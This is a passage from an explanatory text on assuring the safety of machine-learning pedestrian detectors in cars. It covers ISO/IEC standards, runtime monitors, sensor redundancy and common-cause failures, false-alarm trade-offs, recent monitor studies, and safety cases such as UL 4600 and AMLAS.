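Salay and colleagues also wanted different requirements for different functions. Engineers should program a function conventionally if they can specify it completely. For functions they cannot, such as recognising pedestrians, the standard should accept a partial specification and require better control of the training data. A rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, for example, can remove some false detections. SMIRK's developers later applied the same idea by making its runtime monitor reject detections of pedestrians in mid-air. For functions with a high safety grade, Salay and colleagues doubted that more data alone would ever reduce errors enough, so they called for fault tolerance as well. They also advised against encouraging end-to-end learning.

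Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, followed up the part about adaptation. They asked two experts in functional safety about seven techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D and that Salay and colleagues thought needed changing. Both experts replied in writing and then gave interviews, one of 48 minutes and one of 30. The researchers took three suggestions from what the experts agreed on:

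- The standard should put requirements on the training process and the design of the network, because inspecting the connections in a finished network reveals little.
- Testers should measure how sensitive a model is to small disturbances. A slight change in the input should not cause a large change in the output.
- Developers should design tests more carefully, with methods for detecting when a model is uncertain or is dealing with inputs unlike its training data.

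Two experts are far too few to show what the industry thought, and Henriksson and colleagues presented the study as a first step. Its answer on branch coverage is also odd, because a table lists it as covered by current tools while the text calls full coverage of a network irrelevant. Both can be true, since a tool can easily report full coverage of a network, but the figure means very little. The suggestion about unfamiliar inputs remains relevant. Henriksson and Borg later worked on SMIRK, whose monitor checks whether each image resembles the training data.

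Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. ISO replaced the first edition of ISO 26262, its main automotive safety standard, in 2018. The second edition contained no requirements for machine learning, which ISO dealt with in separate documents instead.

### How ISO 21448 treats a car that works as designed

ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Suppose a car with automatic braking drives towards a low sun, and its detector misses a pedestrian, whom the car then hits. The camera and computer work correctly, and the network performs the calculation its developers gave it. The crash falls outside ISO 26262's definition of a hazard because nothing malfunctioned. Under ISO 21448, the miss is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the condition that triggered it.

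Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for such conditions, then improve the system or restrict its use. They also test widely to find dangerous situations nobody has thought of. The Cruise crash in San Francisco, in which no hardware or software had failed, shows why car makers needed this second standard.

ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on sensors and algorithms to interpret a vehicle's surroundings correctly, so it does not cover every use of AI in a car. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 does not cover that controller, although an error in it could still be dangerous.

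### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 applies to all industries. It sets no requirements, but proposes a way to decide how far engineers can rely on existing standards. The decision depends on the AI's role, which TR 5469 calls the usage level, and on how well anyone can assess the technology. The examples in the right-hand column apply the usage levels to a car.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
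|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A camera network whose output makes the car brake |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically | A diagnostic program that looks for signs of a failing camera |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes part of the braking code |
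| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decisions possible | A tool that suggests extra test scenarios |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A driving program that changes how often emergency braking has to act |
| D | Cannot affect a safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A music recommender that runs in isolation from the brakes |

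The committee divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can use existing functional safety standards to develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose parameters they chose and checked themselves. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gap with additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient methods are known.

One component can contain technology from different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's multiplications are ordinary code, so they can be Class I, while the trained model they run is more likely to be Class II or III. An annex on IEC 61508's software techniques is about Class I elements, so the many techniques it marks as applicable to AI may not suit trained models. In several places it adds that a technique suits the libraries but is very difficult to apply to the models.

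SMIRK's detector is at usage level A1, because the car brakes automatically if the monitor accepts a detection. It would be Class II if engineers could show that extra tests, data controls and safeguards make up for what the existing standards lack. The committee also gives a rating of A1 and Class II to a similar camera network in a car and to a warehouse robot that stops when a network's distance estimate shows that something is too close.

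The gas tank from the first section can serve as a different example. Suppose a neural network controls how fast the tank fills, while a conventional electronic vent still protects it. The network is at level C, because it is not part of the safety function but can change how often the vent has to act. In the original example, the pressure would reach bursting point once in ten years, so the vent could fail on one demand in 500. If the network filled the tank carelessly and the pressure got that high once every two years, the vent could fail on only one demand in 2,500:

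permitted failure probability = (1/5,000 per year) / (1/2 per year) = 1/2,500 = 0.0004

That is in the band for SIL 3, whereas the original vent needed only SIL 2. So a network with no safety function of its own can still make the safety function harder to build. A network that filled the tank more carefully than the old controller would have the opposite effect.

The committee then combines the two scales. For Class I, engineers apply the existing standards at any usage level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they have to supplement those standards. The committee knows of no adequate approach for Class III at these levels. At level D, the existing standards are enough even for Class III, because only the separation has to be safe. Level D is also the only level at which the network may keep learning in operation.

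For Class II, the committee recommends working through three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers decide which properties they need, such as robustness to small disturbances. They then choose methods for achieving those properties and set criteria for accepting the results. The criteria must be consistent with their general rule for tolerable risk.

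The scheme is weakest at the boundary between Class II and Class III, because that boundary depends on whether adequate methods exist, which is what an assessor wants to find out. In the car example, the committee asks how engineers can specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image. The methods it lists for specifying the data include selecting images by hand and active learning, in which the model helps choose which images people should label next. Both can improve a data set without specifying what a pedestrian looks like. A cautious team could look at the same list and put the network in Class III.

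### A safety lifecycle for AI in cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions and ISO 21448 to deal with functional insufficiencies. The hazard analysis for the whole vehicle stays under these older standards, so SMIRK's hazard workshop would take place much as before. PAS 8800 applies when engineers turn the results into requirements for a learned detector.

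Its lifecycle runs from those requirements through data, design, testing and safety analysis to operation. The data have their own lifecycle, which looks like a small V-model. Engineers analyse how the data could contribute to harm, set requirements for them, design and build the data set, verify and validate it, and maintain it afterwards. For the braking car, they might realise that a detector trained only on adults could miss children, and so require images of children in different clothes and at different distances. Verification would check whether the data set contained those images, and validation would check whether it was adequate for the detector's real task.

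TR 5469 warns that machine learning developers commonly use "validation" for the checks that determine when to stop training. A developer who reports that a detector has passed validation may therefore mean something much weaker than a safety engineer would expect.

PAS 8800 also replaces the single fixed design with a series of fixed designs, each approved separately. Engineers collect data from cars in use, evaluate new risks, and periodically re-evaluate their safety argument. If they retrain a model, they must validate and approve it again before sending it to cars.

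All this work contributes to an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI in one vehicle, and the evidence can be numerical or qualitative. One annex compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, much as Salay and colleagues had done seven years earlier. Another covers how to identify software units in systems built on neural networks, a problem they had also raised. However, ISO states that PAS 8800 does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which most pedestrian detectors use.

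### The unfinished standards

None of the planned successors was complete in late 2026. TR 5469 is only informative, so ISO and IEC are turning it into TS 22440, a technical specification with requirements. They registered its first part as a project in May 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. DIN, the German standards body, says in the project description in *Artificial intelligence* that engineers should use these requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards. A third part will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, which normally leaves at least one more ballot before publication.

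IEC 61508 is closer to a new edition. The committee circulated a draft of the software part for a vote in February 2025 (cover of IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). The part on hardware and systems reached the final-draft stage in May 2026, and one catalogue lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the vote. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

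The new edition of IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. In the draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, has put online, IEC 61508 applies by itself to Class I software, but to Class II only with the additional requirements in TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, a company with a learned detector could have a current standard that depends on an unfinished one.

Car makers still use the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 while ISO prepares a third edition. No full standard exists yet to replace PAS 8800. ISO's rules allow a PAS to last three years, with one three-year extension, so ISO must convert PAS 8800 into another type of document or withdraw it by the end of 2030.

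### Criticisms and replies

The V-model suits a team that can finish its specification before building, whereas machine learning developers work in repeated training cycles. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, contrasts AI's reliance on data with the conventional top-down lifecycle. It concludes that engineers will have to close the gap with alternative safety arguments.

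The standards allow teams to go through the V more than once. TR 5469 accepts a V-model adapted to such cycles, provided that engineers check after each one that earlier functions still work. PAS 8800 also covers iterative development. But iterating under these standards takes a lot of work, because retraining can affect everything a detector does. If its safety argument depends on 3,000 representative approaches without a complete miss, the team may need another 3,000 for the next version.

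Another criticism is that the new documents contain few numbers. In its robot example, TR 5469 tells engineers to measure performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences and data sets, but gives no passing score for any of them. ISO says in the introduction to PAS 8800 that detailed requirements are "not possible" because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast.

There is good reason not to set one miss rate for every detector. SMIRK's limit of 7 percent within 50 metres would make no sense for a warehouse robot that has to stop within two metres. But IEC 61508 can give numerical bands for systems as different as reactors and traffic lights because it sets them for the safety function and lets engineers work out what each part must achieve. The committees could have included a worked example that went from a tolerable crash rate to a limit on complete misses. Without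 one, two companies could set very different limits for the same kind of car, and an assessor would have no common figure to compare them with.

ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for PAS 8800, and readers also need ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to use it properly. A car maker can easily afford all three, but a student, or a machine learning researcher who is used to reading papers online for free, may never see the requirements. The price therefore makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a company means when it claims to follow a standard. ISO usually defends charging by saying that sales pay for developing standards.

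The restriction on continuous learning is the one that conflicts most directly with MLOps and its frequent releases. Under TR 5469, a network at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, so a car could not adjust its own detector after a near miss. The committee reasons that tests of the original behaviour lose their value as the behaviour changes. If 100,000 cars each adjusted their own detector, the fleet would soon contain 100,000 different detectors, and a clean record for one would be much weaker evidence about the others.

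The restriction still leaves room for much of MLOps. Developers can collect data continuously and retrain a network away from the road, but they cannot release the result automatically just because its average score has gone up. Delaying a release can also lead to deaths if the old detector has a known defect that the new one corrects. Neither TR 5469's classification nor the re-approval step in PAS 8800 removes this conflict between checking a new version and releasing it quickly. A company can prepare by deciding in advance which changes it expects, what evidence each one needs, and how to restrict the cars until the new version is ready. TR 5469 recommends such planning, including a protocol, written during development, for changing the model.

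## How can conventional safeguards and machine learning methods be combined in one system?

A protocol for changes helps engineers keep track of what a detector does, but the detector will still miss some people. Engineers therefore have to design the rest of the car so that a miss rarely ends in a collision. Most of the ways machine learning researchers cope with errors correspond to something safety engineers already do.

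### Four strategies from older engineering

The Swedish philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson identified four safety strategies that recur across engineering. Varshney looked for a machine learning counterpart to each and later, with Alemzadeh, added examples.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. If an airship contains no hydrogen, nobody has to keep sparks away from the gas. The machine learning counterpart is a model whose rules people can read and whose inputs help cause the outcome. At IBM, Varshney's team built a readable model to predict which employees would resign within six months. By reading its rules, the team found that it relied on contract terms that made some staff stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern fitted the past but would not hold in the future. However, nobody knows how to write readable rules for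 recognising a pedestrian from pixels. Explaining a network after training does not solve this, because the explanation is not the rule that the network uses.

Safety reserves are spare capacity. A lift cable that can carry ten times its planned load has a safety factor of ten. In machine learning, developers can train for the worst of several conditions instead of the average. If θ stands for something they do not know about the conditions of use, *R*(*h*, θ) is the expected loss of model *h* under θ, and *R**(θ) is the lowest loss that any model could reach there, they choose the *h* that minimises

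max over θ of *R*(*h*, θ) / *R**(θ)

Suppose the best possible detector would miss 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 4 percent at night. Detector A misses 1 percent by day and 12 percent at night, so its worst ratio to the best possible rate is 3. Detector B misses 2 percent by day and 6 percent at night, so its worst ratio is 2, and the formula selects it. If nine-tenths of the driving is by day, B has a slightly worse average miss rate than A, 2.4 percent against 2.1. This method protects only against conditions someone has listed. Engineers also have no scale for how difficult an image is for a network, whereas they can measure the load on a cable in tonnes.

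Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working. A dead man's switch, for example, stops a train if the driver lets go. The machine learning counterpart is the reject option, where a model declines to answer and a person decides. In IBM's data, for example, one employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion and no similar employee existed, so the team passed the case to a person. It is hard to know when a model should decline. Many models decline when an input is close to the boundary between two answers, but the boundary's position is nearly arbitrary where there was no training data. In a car, there is also no time to ask a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that, at the scale of milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch will work.

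Procedural safeguards are measures outside the product's core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney's examples for machine learning are software that guides non-specialists through setting up a model, and open code that outsiders can audit. But auditors can learn little from the code without the data, which companies often treat as their main asset. Procedures also protect people only if someone enforces them, and Uber failed to enforce its phone policy for test operators.

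*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 300 papers and sorts the methods into three strategies, plus procedural safeguards. It keeps inherently safe design but defines it more strictly, as a model that can be proved free of errors in its intended domain, which no one can yet do for image networks. It replaces safety reserves with "enhancing performance and robustness", and safe fail with "run-time error detection".

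Both replacements lose something. A better detector provides a reserve only if the company doesn't use the improvement to justify a higher top speed, just as a stronger cable provides one only if nobody increases the load. To fail safely, a car must also respond to the errors it detects. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), most research on monitoring stops at flagging a problem. Mohseni and colleagues deliberately covered only the model, not the system around it. Their taxonomy is more useful than Varshney's list as a catalogue of methods, but his list is a better guide to designing a whole car. Mohseni and colleagues recommend combining several strategies because none guarantees error-free performance.

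### A braking system in layers

Engineers designing a new version of the pedestrian-braking car could start by restricting the ODD to town streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. This is inherently safe design because it removes the risk of hitting someone at night. The car also needs a way to check whether it is inside the ODD. A satellite receiver and a clock can check the road and the hour, but detecting fog requires a camera and another learned component. The National Academies suggest training that component on examples from all around the edge of the domain, such as dusk and thin mist. It will still make mistakes, so the engineers should rely on the simple checks where they can.

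Next comes the camera detector. It should report a calibrated probability, which means that about 90 percent of the detections it rates at 0.9 are really pedestrians. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A raw score of 4 normally converts to a probability of 0.98. If only 88 percent of such detections are correct in tests, dividing the score by a temperature *T* of 2 lowers the probability to 0.88. Calibration takes little data, according to the National Academies, but the data must closely resemble what the car will encounter. Calibration doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, because there is no detection to assign a probability to.

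A novelty detector covers some of those cases. One simple design stores the network's internal values for the training images and raises an alarm when a new image's values are too far from all of them. But networks learn only the features their training task requires. If everyone in the training images was upright, training did not require the network to represent posture, and someone lying in the road may produce internal values close to those of an empty street. Developers can test a novelty detector on unusual objects they kept out of training, but they cannot check before release whether future surprises will resemble those objects.

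The radar is a separate channel. It measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, so it does not depend on recognising a person. A runtime monitor then compares the two channels, applies hand-written rules (a pedestrian cannot vanish between one image and the next) and chooses a response:

| Camera | Radar | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the path | Object in the path | Brake at full power |
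| Pedestrian in the path | Nothing | Slow down, and stop if later images confirm the pedestrian |
| No pedestrian | Object in the path | Slow down, and stop if the object stays there |
| Unfamiliar image, or outside the ODD | Either | Slow down and alert the driver |

The fallback, slowing down, is the safe-fail part of the design. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the stopping distance at speed *v* is

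*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 7)

This gives about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. Slowing down also lets the camera take more images of the object before the car reaches it.

The obvious alternatives are worse. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to the driver is dangerous when only two seconds are left. An emergency stop can also be dangerous on a motorway. Some control systems switch from a learned controller to a simpler one that engineers can verify, but this is harder with perception because the simpler controller also has to locate pedestrians. Even slowing down needs its own hazard analysis, since Cruise's pullover was also meant as a fallback and it dragged a woman along the road.

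For the procedural part, the company can store every image that triggered an alarm, have people label it, and use it for retraining. The National Academies also want a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect test data. Two teams are less likely than one to overlook a case such as children on sledges, but if both do, the test will not reveal the gap.

### How much a second sensor adds

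Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian encounter in 100 (10⁻²) and the radar misses one in 1,000 (10⁻³). An encounter here is a whole approach, not a single image. The chance that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(camera misses) × *P*(radar misses, given that the camera misses)

If the failures are independent, a camera miss doesn't change the chance of a radar miss, and both sensors miss in 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ of encounters, or one in 100,000.

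Suppose heavy rain causes many of the camera's misses and also weakens the radar, so that the radar misses one in ten of the encounters that the camera misses. Both sensors then miss the pedestrian in 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻³ of encounters, a hundred times more often than if their misses were independent, although neither sensor's own miss rate has changed. This is the worst possible result, because the radar alone misses only one encounter in 1,000. The camera now misses every pedestrian that the radar misses, so adding it has prevented no misses.

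Assuming one encounter per 1,000 hours, as before, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter gives one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which is within the SIL 3 band. The figure for rain gives one per million hours, which is only SIL 1. Cars use a different scale, but the comparison shows how much can depend on assuming independence.

The rain figures are invented, and real radar usually copes with rain better than a camera does. But even a much smaller overlap would be harmful. If a tenth of the radar's misses have a cause that also makes the camera miss, both sensors miss in about one encounter in 10,000, roughly ten times the rate if their misses were independent. To keep the joint rate below twice the independent rate, the engineers would have to hold shared causes below 1 percent of the radar's misses.

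Safety engineers call these common-cause failures, and weather is only one source. A parked van can hide a child from both sensors. Both may depend on one power supply, or the program that combines their results may have a bug. Two radars may share a frequency, as they did in Uber's test car. Separate power supplies and separate software remove some of these causes. The engineers could exclude heavy rain from the ODD, and a simple rain sensor on the windscreen could help enforce that limit. They can do little about the van except make the car drive past it slowly.

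Two channels can overlap less in bad conditions than in normal ones. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a navigation system with two kinds of alarm in simulation. The alarms largely duplicated each other in normal conditions, but under heavy sensor corruption one warned of many more collisions that the other missed. Engineers therefore have to measure the overlap in each condition that matters, because a figure from normal conditions can be too high or too low for the others.

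The arrangement of the channels matters as much as their number. SMIRK, the braking demonstrator, needs both its radar and its camera to agree before it brakes, so a miss by either one prevents braking. With the miss rates above and independent failures, such a car would miss

1 − (0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percent of pedestrians, slightly more than with the camera alone. SMIRK's developers were not being careless. Their arrangement protects against ghost braking, because both sensors have to be wrong before the car brakes for nothing. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses fewer people but also responds to the false alarms of both.

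### What a false alarm costs

In this example, the camera misses a pedestrian about once in 100,000 hours of driving. If the monitor raises a false alarm once every ten hours, it will raise 10,000 false alarms for each pedestrian the camera misses. A driver could own the car for decades without ever getting a justified alarm.

Whether 10,000 false alarms for each pedestrian protected are acceptable depends mostly on the fallback. If each false alarm slows the car and delays the driver by five seconds, the delays add up to about 14 hours, spread over many drivers. That seems a small loss of usefulness for preventing a serious collision. But if the car makes an emergency stop each time, and one such stop in 10,000 causes a serious rear-end crash, the monitor causes about one serious crash for every pedestrian it protects.

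Decision theory gives a formula for where to set the alarm. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that someone is in the path, *M* the cost of failing to brake for a person, and *F* the cost of braking for nothing. Not braking has an expected cost of *pM*, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The car should therefore brake when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake when the probability is above 1 percent. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. A safety engineer and a product manager who agree on the network, the data and the calibration can still want different thresholds because they disagree about the ratio of *M* to *F*, and collecting more images will not settle that.

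The product manager may have a good argument, because drivers who find the braking annoying may switch it off, and then it protects nobody. But a company can also call a car useful when it only means that customers prefer it, and pedestrians who aren't customers have no part in that choice. The fairest approach is to set the limit on missed pedestrians before anyone knows how many false alarms it will cause. If nobody would want to drive the resulting car, the company can improve the sensors or restrict the ODD further. Raising the threshold should be a documented decision that someone outside the product team approves.

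*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-assisted aircraft landing, uses three measures for the trade-off between safety and availability. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share of dangerous images that it accepts, and availability cost is the share of safe images that it wrongly rejects. Developers should report all three, because a monitor that rejects every image has a perfect safety gain but leaves the aircraft no images to use for landing.

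### Recent measurements of monitors

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) give the clearest recent figures on the trade-off. Their monitor estimates the probability that a detector using lidar, a laser scanner, has missed someone or something. It bases the estimate on simple statistics from the detector's internal layers over several successive scans. They tested it on recorded drives and counted a scan as bad if the detector had missed any road user, or misplaced one by more than three metres, in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. Of the 6,019 test scans, 918 were bad.

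The table gives the false alarm rates they measured. The numbers of scans and the last column follow from those rates.

| Bad scans caught | Good scans wrongly flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (459) | 23.9% (1,219) | 27% |
| 80% (734) | 50.2% (2,561) | 22% |
| 90% (826) | 64.2% (3,275) | 20% |
| 95% (872) | 75.9% (3,872) | 18% |

Every version of the monitor had to flag more than 90 percent of the good scans to catch 99 percent of the bad ones. A car that slowed down for each of those alarms would hardly ever reach its normal speed. About one alarm in six was correct at that setting, which is little better than flagging scans at random, since 15 percent of all scans were bad.

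Such monitors are often scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad scan gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The new monitor scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one scan at a time. The detector's own confidence scored only 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because bad scans tend to contain more objects, so the detector's highest confidence for any object in them is usually high too. An alarm based on that confidence would give the least warning in crowded scenes.

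These results somewhat understate how useful the monitor would be in a braking system. A lorry missed at 45 metres counts as much as a child missed at 10 metres, and the results don't account for the fact that a car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

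Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, had more success with ordinary photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general image model trained without labels. A large mismatch triggers an alarm. They set the alarm threshold to reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people in the test photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5 percent, which is a large gain but still leaves about 15 people in 100 undetected.

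Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same threshold and switched to images unlike the training data. In images with rain, snow or fog that the monitor accepted, the detector found 71.4 percent of the people. The average over all six sets of unfamiliar images was 34.2 percent, but the other five sets contained cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos, which matter little to a car. More worryingly, the new monitor outperformed a simple novelty detector by 19 percentage points on ordinary photographs but by only 3 in bad weather. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected unfamiliar images to cause a mismatch and so trigger the alarm, but in many cases this evidently did not happen.

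Other studies also find that success depends on the kind of distribution shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for predicting how well a model will perform on shifted data, using 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for all complex real-world shifts. A company that tests its monitor by adding computer-generated fog to clear photographs may therefore overestimate the monitor's performance.

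Researchers also disagree about what a novelty detector should detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the internal values of a network trained to tell known classes apart are often a poor basis for recognising new ones. It also criticises ensembles, in which developers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Ensembles get worse at picking out unfamiliar images as developers add more ordinary training data. Networks trained to be unsure about odd images often perform worse under mild changes such as a little drizzle. In partial reply, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changed conditions should raise an alarm even when the model gives the right answer, because an answer that is right by coincidence is no reason to trust the model.

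For the braking car, the ODD settles much of this dispute. If the engineers have included drizzle, the detector has to work in it, and an alarm for drizzle alone is false. If they have excluded it, the alarm is correct whatever the detector outputs. Inside the ODD, the monitor should be judged by whether it catches wrong outputs, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend, because many unfamiliar images are harmless and detectors also make mistakes on familiar ones. An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers found that most monitors that flag unfamiliar images did poorly on this test, raising many false alarms and missing many errors.

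### Does a learned monitor share the detector's blind spots?

Critics object that a learned monitor inherits the weaknesses of the component it monitors. It often uses the same camera and training images, and in designs such as *TRIM* it also uses the detector's internal values. If a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge barely changes those values, the monitor has little evidence that the detector missed someone. A second monitor does not help if it has the same weakness.

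The lidar figures show how quickly caution leads to constant false alarms. This weakens the argument that the monitor has an easier job because it only has to assess whether an image is reliable, not find the people in it, and can err on the side of caution.

A better reply is to give the monitor information that the detector does not have. Zimmermann and colleagues did this with DINO, and the gain on ordinary photographs was substantial. But DINO receives the same image as the detector, so it cannot help if glare has hidden the pedestrian. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes using several different perception models. Within a safety zone, a majority of them must confirm each object, and the monitor raises a flag when the models differ by more than a limit derived from the hazard analysis. This should catch errors that only one model makes, but if every model misses the same pedestrian,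 they agree and the monitor raises no flag. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and networks trained on similar images probably do too.

The strongest reply is to use a check that was not trained on images. Neither the radar nor a rule that people cannot float in mid-air depends on the training set. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that other sensors are good at catching geometric errors, such as an object in the wrong place, but cannot check a purely semantic judgement. The radar can detect something in the road but may not show whether it is a child or a cardboard box. That distinction matters less if the vehicle slows down for both.

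The objection is therefore a good reason not to count a learned monitor as an independent layer, but the monitor can still be useful. If tests show that it flags half of the camera's misses at an acceptable false alarm rate, it halves the number of people the camera misses without warning, even if it shares most of the detector's weaknesses. The engineers can then claim a factor of two for it. To claim a factor of 1,000 for the radar, they would have to show that it detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians the camera misses. That would take about 3,000 camera misses without the radar also missing a pedestrian, or some 300,000 encounters.

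## How can a team argue that a system with a learned component is safe enough?

Those 300,000 encounters would support one claim about one radar. A decision to sell the car depends on hundreds of such claims about the brakes, the camera, the training images and the streets where people will drive. In a safety case, engineers arrange these claims into an argument that someone who did not build the car can follow and challenge.

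### The parts of a safety case

Every safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. Engineers split it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results, analyses or maintenance records. In the argument, they explain why the smaller claims together make the larger one true. They must also list their assumptions, which are statements they rely on but do not prove.

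| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car fails to detect at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters |
| Argument | The camera misses at most one in 100, and the radar detects at least 999 of every 1,000 that the camera misses |
| Evidence | Test records for the camera, and for the radar in the encounters where the camera failed |
| Assumption | The test encounters resemble those on the roads where customers will drive |

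A claim can be false even when the evidence offered for it is sound, for example if the team tested the radar in all encounters instead of only those where the camera failed. An assessor can spot this mistake only if the team has written the argument down. Many teams draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal author, is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case for the whole product. According to the National Academies, the safety case must document design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigation measures, give evidence and reasoning for each claim, and develop along with the product. The standard also lists many hazards and common mistakes, and for most items the team must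 either deal with them or explain why they do not apply. It does not set a crash rate or prescribe sensors.

The standard also calls for an independent assessor and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific claims. If the safety case includes a claim that the camera misses at most one pedestrian in 100, the company has to keep counting misses after release, and a higher rate means that the claim was wrong. PAS 8800 calls for a similar argument, but only for the AI in a vehicle. The hardest part is judging how much evidence is enough, and both documents leave that to the team and its assessor.

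### Scenarios instead of one average

The National Academies propose a revised V-model that would produce much of this evidence. On the left arm, engineers divide the ODD into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway. For each scenario, they can specify the weather, the parked vehicles and any attacks the system must withstand.

An ordinary component would then get a written specification. For a learned component, engineers specify how much training data each scenario needs and how the data must vary. To find out, they collect a small data set, train on it and plot a learning curve, which shows how the error falls as they add data. Such curves often follow a power law:

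error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of images, *a* and *b* describe how the error falls, and *c* is the part of the error that more images of the same kind cannot remove. Suppose a detector misses 8 percent of wheelchair users after training on 10,000 images of them, and 4 percent after 40,000. If *c* is zero, *b* is 0.5, and reaching 1 percent takes 640,000 images. If *c* is 2 percent, because of blurred pictures or wrong labels, no number of similar images will bring the error down to 1 percent. The team then needs better cameras or labels, or has to handle the errors elsewhere in the car. The National Academies treat the error target as a trade-off between the costs of these options.

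Each scenario gets its own target. Suppose the limit is one complete miss in 1,000 encounters, and a detector completely misses 0.05 percent of adults and 1 percent of children. If children make up 2 percent of encounters, the overall rate is about 0.07 percent and the detector passes. Outside a school, where children might make up 20 percent of encounters, the rate is 0.24 percent and the detector fails. A detector that meets the limit for adults and children separately also meets it overall, whatever the mix. The National Academies want public benchmarks to work in a similar way. Each data set would include how severe the harm could be in each scenario, and a model would have to keep the risk below a limit across a range of mixes.

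On the right arm, the separate verification team tests every scenario with its own data. It also checks whether the component relies on accidental patterns, for example by changing an image's background and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Several teams can check the requirements by writing them independently and comparing the results. Close agreement suggests that the requirements are sound.

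The main drawback is the amount of testing. At 3,000 clean encounters per scenario, a catalogue of 200 scenarios would take 600,000 encounters. The proposal also needs better tools for specifying data, which the National Academies list as a research gap. Mathematical proofs about networks could replace some tests, but researchers have demonstrated them mainly on small image collections, and the National Academies place these methods orders of magnitude behind current perception models.

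### AMLAS, from scoping to deployment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers only the learned component but describes the work in more detail, with six stages and 34 defined items of documentation and evidence. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021, and the developers of SMIRK, the braking demonstrator, followed it.

| Stage | What the team does |
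|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into requirements that engineers can test on the component |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data, then builds separate sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model and tests it on the internal test data |
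| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that had no influence on training |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system, tests it in realistic scenarios and keeps a log of its errors |

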